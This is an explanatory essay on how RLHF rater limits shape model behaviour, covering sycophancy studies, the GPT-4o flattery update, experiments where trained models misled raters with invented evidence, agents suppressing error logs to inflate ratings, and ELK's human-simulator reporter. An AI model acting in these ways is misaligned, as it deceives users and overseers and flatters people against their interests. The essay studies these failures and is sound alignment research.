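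Optimization should make answers to the other 60% to 70% of questions more accurate. To check this, the researchers took the highest-scoring of N answers from a separate policy. As N grew, sycophancy increased on questions where the reward model had favoured agreement and decreased where it had favoured correction.

Sharma and colleagues had earlier found mixed effects with Claude 2's reward model. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy: changing an answer to match the user's beliefs and repeating the user's mistakes. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, repeating mistakes became more common, as did praising arguments that the user liked. The covariance formula allows both results because whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the questions and the starting policy's answers as well as the reward model.

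### A penalty for agreement

If training favours agreement too much, developers can lower the scores of agreeing answers. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy:

corrected score = r − λA, where λ = max{0, (1/t) · log(m₁ / m₀)}

The penalty applies only to requests that signal a false belief. In the example with a 0.5 gap, λ is 0.5, so a policy that starts by flattering 10% of the time stays at 10%. The policy trained on the corrected score is closer in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy than any other policy that meets this condition, so the penalty changes the rest of training as little as possible.

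The penalty stops flattery from increasing but doesn't remove what was there before training. It also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and someone has to know which users are wrong. A neutral reply may look like a soft endorsement, which makes agreement hard to detect. A policy optimized against an imperfect detector may also learn to flatter in ways the detector misses. Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in 2024 by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward, according to Shapira and colleagues, who haven't tested whether their own minimal version preserves more of RLHF's benefits.

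Developers could also change who supplies the labels. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers, because a user with a false belief is likely to prefer the answer that agrees with it. An independent rater is less likely to hold the same belief. The results for invalid moral claims fit this conjecture, since Chatbot Arena's voters are real users. The overall gaps fit it less well, because HH's crowdworkers only played the part of users, yet HH had a slightly larger gap than Chatbot Arena.

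### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into this problem on a large scale on 25 April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more flattering. Users complained, and the company began to withdraw the update three days later. It explained what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI said this signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update also included several other changes, some involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI thought each change had looked beneficial alone, but believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the changes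 were made together, the episode doesn't show how much the buttons contributed.

OpenAI released the update because its standard evaluations looked good and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy. The user trial couldn't easily expose the problem, because it measured the same approval that the new reward signal had encouraged.

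### Whether more capable models flatter less

The evidence on whether more capable models are less sycophantic is mixed. Shapira and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which sycophancy increased with model size. But when Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from 2023, GPT-4 was the least affected by users suggesting an answer. Llama 2 was the most affected, and a wrong suggestion reduced its accuracy by up to 27%. Greater knowledge plausibly helps with factual questions like these, though the assistants came from three companies and differed in much more than capability.

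Knowledge may help less when people ask for personal advice, because there is often no fact to check. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models, ranging from Mistral-7B to GPT-5, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that even the least sycophantic model far exceeded the human rate. It describes a user who asked whether it was wrong to have hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the user's intention "commendable".

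One of the study's best-known figures doesn't show whether the models were flattering users or judging poorly. In 2,000 Reddit disputes where commenters had found the poster at fault, the models cleared the poster 51% of the time. They had to choose between two verdicts, so guessing would have produced about 50%. The evidence for flattery comes more from the open-ended advice questions, where the models endorsed users' actions much more often than human advisers did. Cheng and colleagues ran these evaluations between March and August 2025, so the results also provide little evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

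More recent results suggest that sycophancy can also come from sources other than human labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model against a language-model judge whose scoring instructions emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than with instructions that played these values down. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Replacing raters with an AI judge therefore doesn't remove the problem if the judge's instructions reward the same qualities.

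Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement with the user by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed a persona also increased it, even when the persona was someone else's. Long analytical text slightly reduced it.

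## Judging work the rater cannot check

The rater in the ibuprofen example could have found the drug interaction on a pharmacy website in a minute. Suppose she instead has to compare two forty-page treatment plans for a rare cancer. She can tell which reads better and which cites more studies, but not which would keep the patient alive longer. Even if she is rested, has clear instructions and is immune to flattery, she has to guess from things like the style and the citations.

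Raters have to guess more as models improve, because training removes the faults they notice first. Suppose ten reports by an early model contain 80 errors that a rater would notice and 20 that she would miss, while ten reports by a later model contain 5 and 15. The later model makes fewer errors of both kinds, but the share she would miss has risen from 20% to 75%. In many pairs of its reports, neither report has an error she can see, so she chooses based on fluency, length or whether a program passes the few tests she has time to run. Her choices contain little information about the remaining errors, and they reward reports for appearing to have none.

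### An experiment on misled raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch. They used two tasks with known correct answers (gold labels). In QuALITY, a reading test, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (somewhat under 4,000 words) and argued for its choice. Readers with no time limit had established the correct answer. In APPS, a set of programming problems, a program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 34.

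The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on rewards that stood in for human judgment. For QuALITY they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments in this task and the other on general preference labels from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for APPS, so they rewarded any program that passed a problem's two easiest tests. This imitated the programmers in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests before deciding.

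Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged outputs from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes per question and could refer to the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that raters accepted | Raters' overall error rate | Rise in approval |
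|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

Raters approved of the outputs more often, although the outputs became barely more correct. The abstract reports that the rate of accepting wrong outputs rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. These are percentage points, and in relative terms both rates rose by about 60%. The comparison uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong doesn't distort the result.

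Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and then defended the other, which revealed its mistakes. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up economic statistics, and a rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model's incorrect programs were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious bugs that raters look for first. Raters spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, but still made more mistakes in judging them.

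At a typical reading speed, the three-minute limit would let raters read about a fifth of a QuALITY passage. People with more time had supplied the correct answers, so these raters lacked time more than ability. Their situation resembles paid rating under a quota, but these results are weaker evidence about work that nobody could check.

### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the training code cut the QuALITY passages to about 480 tokens before giving them to the policy. GPT-4o rated roughly 87% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage. The policy usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the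 reward model couldn't recognise it, so the policy could raise its score only by arguing more convincingly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the general reward model, and switched the policy to Llama 3.1, a newer model that could handle long texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. With Llama 3.1 but shortened passages, accuracy remained close to chance, which suggests that most of the gain came from access to the full passage.

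According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters can't read long documents either. That is a reasonable thing to study, but their paper doesn't mention this choice and presents the training as a standard RLHF pipeline. The objection therefore holds against the claim that ordinary RLHF produced this effect. The finding about people still stands, since real readers with the passage in front of them accepted more of the model's wrong arguments after it was trained. The reading experiment is best understood as showing what happens when the reward doesn't depend at all on whether an answer is true.

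Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings and didn't use human raters, so they haven't shown how often the repaired model would mislead people. The programming result seems more reliable to me than the reading result would be on its own, because only about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and the wrong programs passed the raters' own tests. But a 384-token limit on each program may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read.

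Both reading models were small, and their accuracy was close to chance when training began. A much more capable model would answer most of these questions correctly, so it would have fewer wrong answers to defend. The same problem could return on harder tasks, where the model is again unsure and the raters can check even less.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

More time wouldn't help a rater who never sees the evidence. An AI agent that installs software or searches the web does much of its work out of view, and the rater may see only a log or a summary. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study a rater who fills in the rest with guesses. Let s be everything that happened, o(s) the part she sees, and G(s) the true value of s. After seeing o, she gives each possible history s′ a probability B(s′ | o). She then judges by expected value:

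G_obs(s) = Σ over s′ of B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′)

If the same events always look the same to the rater, ordinary RLHF with unlimited labels recovers G_obs up to a constant and trains the policy to maximize it. In the earlier notation, G is the true score u, and G_obs − G is the shared error b.

Suppose the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best. Lang and colleagues prove that the policy that looks best must then have at least one of two faults:

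- **Deceptive inflation** means looking better than one is. Compared with the truly best policy, the policy makes the rater overestimate its results by more on average, and it gets a higher G_obs.
- **Overjustification** means paying too much to make good work visible. The policy makes the rater underestimate its results by less on average, but its true value G is lower.

Their examples involve an agent that installs software while the rater reads its log. In a simplified version with invented values, an installation works half the time. Success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error message −4, and a failure with the message suppressed −5, because the user discovers the problem later. Skipping the installation is worth 0. Installing with errors visible is therefore worth 1 on average, and installing with errors suppressed is worth 0.5.

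If the agent hides the errors from a failed installation, the log is empty, just as it is when the agent skips the installation. A rater who thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log hides a failure values an empty log at −0.5. To her, suppressing errors then looks worth 2.75 on average, compared with 1 for installing openly, so RLHF selects suppression. This behavior, called deceptive inflation, persists until she thinks an empty log is at least 80% likely to hide a failure.

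Overjustification happens when the rater is too suspicious. Suppose a second installation always works and is worth 5, but leaves nothing in the log unless the agent turns on detailed logging. Detailed logging gives the user too much text to read, which reduces the value to 3. A rater who sees an empty log and thinks there is only a 50% chance that the installation worked values it at 2.5, so RLHF selects detailed logging and loses 2 points of real value.

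Trusting the empty log can also mislead the rater, because an agent that skips the installation produces one too. In Lang and colleagues' version, an installation can fail and show an error, so skipping it can look better than trying. Agents trained on the choices of a very trusting simulated rater skipped it.

These raters' beliefs stay fixed, whereas a real rater who discovered a few hidden failures would become more suspicious. The gap between G_obs and G disappears if the rater knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about its environment, but Lang and colleagues consider that unrealistic. Their theorem also does not show how large the loss will be in practice.

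### What unlimited labels leave open

A learner that knew exactly what the rater believed might try to work backwards from her choices to the true values. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes fails even with unlimited labels. A candidate value function G̃ fits all her choices exactly when:

G̃ = G + G′ + c

Here c is a constant, and G′ is any change in the values that averages to zero under her beliefs, whatever she sees. The only other requirement is that rewards for individual states can add up to G′. If G′ can be nonzero, the labels can't determine the true values.

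In the first installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose the rater always thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent suppressed them. Her choices reveal only the average value of success under that belief, which is 6. The value could be 6 in both cases, or it could be 2 without suppression and 18 with it, because 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 18 is also 6. A learner that learned the second pair of values would suppress errors, even if it modeled the rater's beliefs perfectly.

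More labels of the same kind would not help, because the rater never sees anything that distinguishes the two cases. In the logging example, by contrast, Lang and colleagues show that her choices determine the true values if the learner knows her beliefs. Modelling raters' beliefs can therefore recover missing information only in some situations.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the rater

The learner may have information that the rater lacks, so the rater could ask it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why it is hard to train the learner to answer honestly. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. A model predicts what the cameras will show after each possible plan, and people judge whether the predicted video looks good. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that they still show a diamond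 after a thief has taken the real one.

To predict that video correctly, the model has to represent the tampering internally. Developers could therefore train an additional component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on people's answers in cases simple enough for people to understand, and hope that it also answered correctly in complicated ones.

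The reporter can fit those answers in two ways. A direct translator reports what the model has worked out about the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. When people judge the simple cases correctly, both give the same answers and so have the same training loss. When the camera shows a fake diamond that would fool everyone, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes.

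Mistakes in the labels favor the simulator over the translator. If a trick fools people in 100 out of 10,000 training cases, the simulator can match all 10,000 labels, while the translator matches only 9,900. Correcting the 100 labels only restores the tie. Similarly, a model asked whether daily ibuprofen use is safe can answer with the medical facts or with what its rater believes about them.

Christiano and colleagues think training could plausibly produce a translator despite the tie, because the model has already inferred what is going on and only has to express it. A simulator needs an account of how people reason, although a large language model probably learns much of that from its training text. Christiano and colleagues look for any conceivable case in which a training strategy fails, so their counterexamples show that failure is possible but not how likely it is.

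Better labels can rule out some simulators. For example, a person could invent a way to tamper with the camera that onlookers would miss, then label the result herself. Her label would rule out a reporter that simulates an onlooker, but not one that simulates a person careful enough to consider every trick a human might devise. The second reporter would still fail when the tampering depends on physics that no human knows. Giving raters AI help would let them label harder cases, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a simulator of a rater with the same help could match those labels too.

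Developers could also reward some property other than agreement with the labels. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the model's internal state, since a simulator might ignore most of that state. But a simulator could earn this reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick among the possibilities a person would consider. Its answers would then vary as required without being any more accurate about the diamond.

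Christiano and colleagues also propose checking answers against one another. Suppose a harmless-looking pattern of memory access makes tampering likely, but people don't know this. Whenever the pattern appears, the camera shows a safe diamond unexpectedly often. A simulator would treat tampering and a successful defence as competing explanations, so the two would be strongly negatively correlated in its reports. A translator would report that they are independent. Penalizing the suspicious correlation would favour the translator, although Christiano and colleagues describe how a more elaborate simulator could adjust its answers to avoid the penalty.

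### How easily AI persuades people

How far a model could exploit its raters' ignorance depends partly on how persuasive it can be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human experts in conversations about ten UK policy proposals. Participants rated their agreement with a proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The AI models moved them 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The models moved participants 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

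In another experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with the AI model raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

The advantage seems to come largely from the amount of information. The models' replies were more than five times as long as the debaters', and they made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the number of claims fell to about 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also barely noticed inaccuracy: the share of false claims correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

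A rater's sense of whether an answer is misleading may be a poor guide when the answer is long and full of specific claims. The effect on attitudes shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that doesn't help a rater who submits a judgment within minutes of reading.

The results don't show that raters' labels are wrong to the same extent. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions about contested policies, and nobody paid the participants to find mistakes. The researchers also told the models to persuade, so the experiments show that the models can persuade people but not that RLHF makes them tend to do so. Raters also usually compare two answers, often from similar models. If both are equally persuasive, much of the effect cancels and raters can still prefer the better answer.

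### When checking is easier than producing

Raters don't need to be able to do the work they judge, because checking is often easier than producing. It takes a while to find the factors of 8,633 by hand, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to confirm them. A reader can look up a quotation, and a programmer can run a program she couldn't have written. A proof assistant, software that checks every step of a formal proof, can confirm a result the rater doesn't understand.

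Where tests or proofs exist, developers can use them instead of human judgment. Wen and colleagues tested this by rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every APPS test. Correctness improved, and the outputs misled raters much less than after training on models that imitate human judgment. This supports the view that the solution is a better check, and that optimization itself isn't the main problem.

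A few tests are a much weaker check, especially after a policy has trained on similar ones. One program in the experiment passed all four tests that a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests for that problem. If the rater's tests had been a random sample of the APPS tests, this would have happened only about once in 200 attempts. More likely, training had favoured programs that handled simple inputs, and the rater tested simple inputs. Passing a few tests doesn't show that a program works on other inputs, though failing one is enough to reject it.

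Checking work can also take too long even when it is easier than producing it. If checking takes a tenth as long as producing, an expert needs six minutes to check an hour's work but about five weeks to check a year's. In Wen and colleagues' study, programmers had ten minutes for each program and could run tests, yet they misjudged 31% of programs even before the model was trained with RLHF. As models take on longer projects, raters will need either much more time or a way to check the parts separately.

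A proof or test covers only what someone thought to specify. A proof that hospital software never assigns two patients to one bed doesn't show that it admits the sickest patients first. Many important qualities, such as the wisdom of advice or the fairness of a policy, have no specification to check against.

A rater comparing the two cancer plans could confirm the quotations, check the doses against published limits and redo the arithmetic. She still couldn't observe which plan would have worked better, because the patient can follow only one. Training on her checks would improve all three, but the choice between treatments would still depend on how convincing each plan looked to her.

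## How far a capable learner can correct its raters unaided

A large language model's training text contains many examples of people calling each other honest, helpful or evasive. If the model has learned from these what people mean by a helpful answer, preference labels only need to indicate that it should give answers of that kind.

A capable model needs few labels to identify the right standard despite rater errors. Suppose it has learned 1,000 possible standards for an answer, from "accurate" to "written in short words". The labels match the right standard 80% of the time and each of the others 50% of the time, as coin flips would. After 100 labels, the right standard has matched about 80 and the best-matching of the other 999 has matched about 66, so the model can pick out the right one. Correcting the 20 or so faulty labels would not change its choice. On this view, most work on improving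 raters, questions and interfaces loses its value once the learner knows enough.

But the calculation leaves out the standard of predicting what the rater will click on, as the human simulator does in the diamond example. That standard might match 90 of the 100 labels, so a learner can correct its raters only if something makes it favour a standard that fits the labels slightly worse.

### Strong students with weak supervisors

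OpenAI researchers tested the optimistic view in 2023 by letting a small language model stand in for the human rater. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels alone. The small model is the weak supervisor and the larger one the strong student. For comparison, they also trained the larger model directly on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. They then measured how much of the gap the student had closed:

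share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Weak-to-strong generalization means the student beats its supervisor, as it did in nearly every setting tested. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model.

| Task family | Share of the gap recovered with plain training |
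|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size |
| Predicting ChatGPT preference labels | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

The worst result is for reward modelling, the task that matters most here. But that task was scored against human raters' choices, so a strong model that avoided the raters' mistakes would have scored lower for it. The result shows that a strong model had trouble reconstructing human preferences from a small model's poor imitation of them, but not whether a strong model can do better than the humans.

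Burns and colleagues improved some of these results with simple changes. One was a confidence loss, an extra training term that rewards the student for confident predictions even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a follow-up, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried several methods and found that only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

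For reward modelling, training the student first on the text of the answers, without the preferences, raised recovery by roughly 10 to 20 points. Combining this with stopping the training at the ideal moment brought recovery to between 30% and 40%, but finding that moment required the correct labels.

Students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse, sometimes well before they had seen all the data once, because they had begun to copy the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, plain training should produce a perfect copy of the supervisor, with no improvement over it. The student's advantage therefore depends on not fitting the supervisor's labels too closely.

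In experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. This is the best experimental evidence that capability itself helps. But Burns and colleagues caution that human mistakes may be much easier for future models to copy. Their strong models had little reason to learn how small language models go wrong, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say.

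In a more recent study, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used several real preference datasets. They trained students with 8 billion parameters on labels from supervisors with 1 to 2 billion, then tested each student on the dataset it had trained on and on others with the same broad aim, such as helpfulness. Students' gains over their supervisors on the training dataset often failed to carry over to the others. One student beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on its training dataset but by only 0.52 points on another.

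Their remedy penalizes the student when its internal representations move far from where they were before this training. For a student trained on UltraFeedback, it raised the gain on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 0.60 to 4.41 points. That fits the optimistic view, since it suggests that the original model already represented something general about good answers, which narrow training was overwriting. But even with the remedy, a student trained on HelpSteer3 ended up 2.61 points less accurate than its supervisor on Anthropic's data.

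### Which errors the student leaves behind

Theoretical work since 2023 gives a fairly consistent explanation of how a student can outperform the supervisor it was trained to copy. The student improves on the supervisor by failing to copy some of its errors, and it inherits the rest.

Suppose the right score for an answer is 10, and the supervisor gives it 11 or 13, equally often, depending on which data it was trained on. The supervisor's average squared error is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5. A student that learns to give the average of the two scores, 12, has a squared error of 4. This reduction of 1 equals the student's average squared disagreement with its supervisor. The remaining 4 comes from a tendency to score too high, which both versions of the supervisor share.

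Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove a general version:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + ε

The misfit is the average disagreement between student and supervisor. The term ε is zero when the student's predictions equal the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. In one example, a form of linear regression, ε provably vanishes as the student grows, while the misfit stays positive. A larger student therefore helps by averaging out chance effects of the supervisor's training. In the example with scores of 11 and 13, it would not reduce the remaining 4.

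Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, reach a compatible result by following training step by step, also in linear regression. They split the bound on the student's error into a mismatch between the two models' features, noise passed on by the supervisor, and error from the student's own training. A strong student filters out much of the noise and recovers roughly what the supervisor would have learned under ideal conditions. For a human rater, this would be like recovering the choices she makes when she is rested and never hits the wrong button, and those choices would still reflect her tastes.

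A student can also overcome some of the errors that come from a supervisor's limited capacity. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies simple networks in which only the last layer learns and the supervisor has too few neurons. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the student's error can at best be the square of the supervisor's, so if the supervisor's error is 0.1, the student's could be as low as 0.01. The student has to stop training at the right time to get this benefit, because if it trains indefinitely, it reproduces the supervisor.

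Errors that come from misleading patterns in the data are harder to remove. For example, most photographs of cows show grass and most of camels show sand, so a model may learn to classify the background. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, compare the share of unusual cases, such as a cow on sand, in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labels for the student. If the shares are equal, their student always beats its supervisor given enough labels. If they differ, the student can fail to beat it even with unlimited labels, and the gain tends to shrink as the difference grows.

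Raters could be in a similar position. Someone who has learned from doctors and textbooks that confident advice is usually right may judge chatbot answers, where confidence is a less reliable sign of accuracy. Liu and colleagues improved their students across several image benchmarks and ten pairs of models by retraining them on the examples the students were most confident about. This method seems less promising for correcting a preference that most raters share, because a student that has learned the preference well will be confident about it too.

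### Two worlds that look the same

When a developer has several flawed sources of labels, such as crowdworkers, experts and AI judges, trusting the most accurate one can be a mistake. Li and Cai (2026) show in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a source's value depends on which of its errors reach the student model. They assume a linear student, which in the main case copies the part of the source's scores that its features can express and drops the rest.

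Their central example uses three abstract features, which can stand for properties of a chatbot's answers. Each answer is formal or casual, long or short, and technical or plain, with each property coded as +1 or −1 and varying independently. Two raters score the answers:

rater 1 = 2 · formal + long + technical

rater 2 = −2 · formal + long − technical

The student can detect formality and length but not technical language, so it learns 2 · formal + long from rater 1 and −2 · formal + long from rater 2.

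In world one, the true value of an answer is ½ · formal + technical. In world two, it is the negative of that, −½ · formal − technical. Every row of the table except the last gives average squared errors.

| | World one | World two |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student trained on rater 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Rater 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student trained on rater 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Student trained on the best mixture | 2 | 2 |
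| Weight on rater 1 in the best mixture | 5/8 | 3/8 |

In world one, rater 1 is right about technical language, but her student can't express this and so does worse than she does. Rater 2's student does better than rater 2 because it drops her mistake about technical language. In world two, everything is reversed. A mixture of the two raters' scores does better than either alone because it can get formality exactly right. No mixture removes the preference for length, because both raters share it.

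A learner that has only answers and the raters' scores gets the same data in both worlds, so even with unlimited answers it can't determine whether to trust rater 1 more or less than rater 2. The safest choice is to weight them equally, which makes the squared error 0.25 higher than that of the best mixture in either world. Li and Cai prove that no method can guarantee a smaller expected loss without clean labels, meaning scores from a source known to be reliable.

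If these two worlds are the only possibilities, a single error-free label is enough to tell them apart, because every answer has opposite, nonzero values in the two worlds. In general, clean labels have to estimate a few unknown quantities, at most one fewer than the number of supervisors. With n clean labels, the expected extra error from choosing imperfect weights is at most:

v · d / n

Here d measures how much the scores leave unresolved, and v is an upper limit on the average squared difference between the clean labels and the learner's best prior guess. With ten supervisors, d is at most 9, so if v is 1, 900 clean labels are enough to bring the extra error down to 0.01, however many features the student uses. This suggests that it makes sense to get most of the information from cheap labels and use a much smaller clean set to determine how far to trust each source.

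Clean labels on randomly chosen answers can miss rare cases. If one answer in 1,000 contains a particular kind of mistake, a random sample of 1,000 answers will include no example of it 37% of the time. It therefore matters which answers a developer chooses for clean labeling.

These guarantees apply to squared error and a linear student. Preference training normally uses a logistic loss, and a language model's features change during training, so the numerical results won't apply directly. Li and Cai's experiments are all synthetic and don't show how often accuracy and value diverge in practice. The underlying ambiguity affects any kind of student, because ratings reveal only the sum of true value and error.

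Making the student more expressive doesn't resolve the ambiguity either. If the student could also detect technical language, it would copy each rater exactly, so it wouldn't outperform either of them.

Prior knowledge is more useful. A pretrained model may have read that people asking about medicines usually want plain language, which would make world two more likely before it sees any scores. Li and Cai's result doesn't rule this out, since it concerns what a learner can infer from the scores alone. Good prior knowledge also makes v smaller, so the developer needs fewer clean labels. But without any clean labels, the developer has to take the model's belief about people's preferences on trust.

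### Is there a window?

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth describes how a learner might end up with the right standard despite biased ratings. He observes that image models often develop a simple internal representation of trees without being told to. He thinks this happens because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about an object that matters for predicting things far away from it. He gives a roughly 70% chance that models trained for prediction will represent human values in a similarly simple way.

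If models do learn a representation of human values, training on human feedback could make use of it. Wentworth assumes that the feedback is always a proxy for what people value. But if the data are noisy enough, human values may predict the feedback about as well as anything else the model has learned. The model would then use those values as a stand-in for the proxy.

For a capable learner to correct its raters unaided, the data must be good enough to show that human values are the relevant concept, but too poor for the model to discover that it can predict the ratings better by modelling the raters. Wentworth says there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions. He gives this step a 10% to 20% chance of success if a simple representation of human values exists, and the whole path about 10% in the short term.

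A simplified calculation shows how quickly a learner could stop favouring human values over a model of its raters. Suppose these two standards disagree on only 1% of comparisons, and raters choose what the rater model predicts in 90% of those disagreements. Suppose also that the learner initially favours human values by a million to one, because that standard is much simpler. Each disagreement shifts the odds by a factor of 9, usually towards the rater model. The odds become even after about eight disagreements, or 800 comparisons. The HH training set is about 200 times that size.

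| Situation | Comparisons until the rater model draws level |
|---|---|
| Values favoured by a million to one | about 800 |
| Same, with 20% of labels flipped at random | about 2,750 |
| Values favoured by only a hundred to one | about 260 |
| Same, with disagreements in 0.1% of comparisons | about 2,600 |

Greater capability probably moves both edges of the window. A learner with a clearer concept of human values needs fewer labels to identify that concept, as in the example with 1,000 standards. But the rater model is also less complicated for a learner that already knows how hurried people judge text, which is the change from the first row to the third. Whether the window narrows depends on which kind of knowledge improves faster, and nobody has measured this.

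Language models don't train by explicitly comparing two standards, so the numbers are only illustrative. A model might keep using the first standard that works and correct it only slightly. Larger students copied fewer errors, which somewhat supports this, but students got worse as training continued, which is evidence against it.

The last row of the table shows how better human judgment could help. Removing nine in ten of the errors caused by raters' shared habits makes the window about ten times as long. Removing random flips shortens it, because the shared habits become easier to detect. A capable learner may therefore make it more important to correct raters' shared mistakes, even if it makes catching random flips less important.

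### Replacing labels with written principles

If a model already understands what people mean by helpful, developers could describe the standard in words instead of collecting thousands of human preference judgments. Anthropic's Constitutional AI made this approach well known in 2022. A model reads two answers and a written principle, and its choice of the answer that fits the principle better becomes a preference label. Given the principle "prefer the answer a careful pharmacist would give", a capable model should choose the ibuprofen answer with the warning. It can label a million comparisons this way without fatigue affecting its choices.

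There is some evidence that AI labels can work at least as well as human ones. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) compares models trained on human labels with models trained on labels from a language model with 125 million parameters. On HH, a model with 1.3 billion parameters reached a gold reward accuracy of 64.4 with human labels and 65.9 with the smaller model's labels. Keeping only the 30% of labels that the smaller model was most confident about raised the score to 67.7.

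However, that model applied no written principles and had learned its preferences from training data. It seems to have succeeded more by averaging out noise in existing preferences than by replacing human judgment.

SEAM, one of the methods Le and colleagues tested, comes closer. The strong model writes rationales based on principles, and the weak supervisor uses them to choose the label. A student trained on HelpSteer3 was 9.95 and 6.25 points more accurate than the supervisor on two other helpfulness datasets, but 15.67 points less accurate on HelpSteer3 itself. Principles may carry over well because they don't reflect the habits of one group of raters. But the test counts each dataset's own labels as correct, so it can't show whether the large shortfall on HelpSteer3 came from discarding the raters' bad habits or their good judgment.

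The main objection to relying on written principles is that people still have to write and check them. "Choose the more helpful answer" leaves the meaning of "helpful" to the model. In the example about a friend's fiancé, knowing what both groups of raters want doesn't settle which principle to write. Burns and colleagues also note that Constitutional AI still used an initial phase of RLHF.

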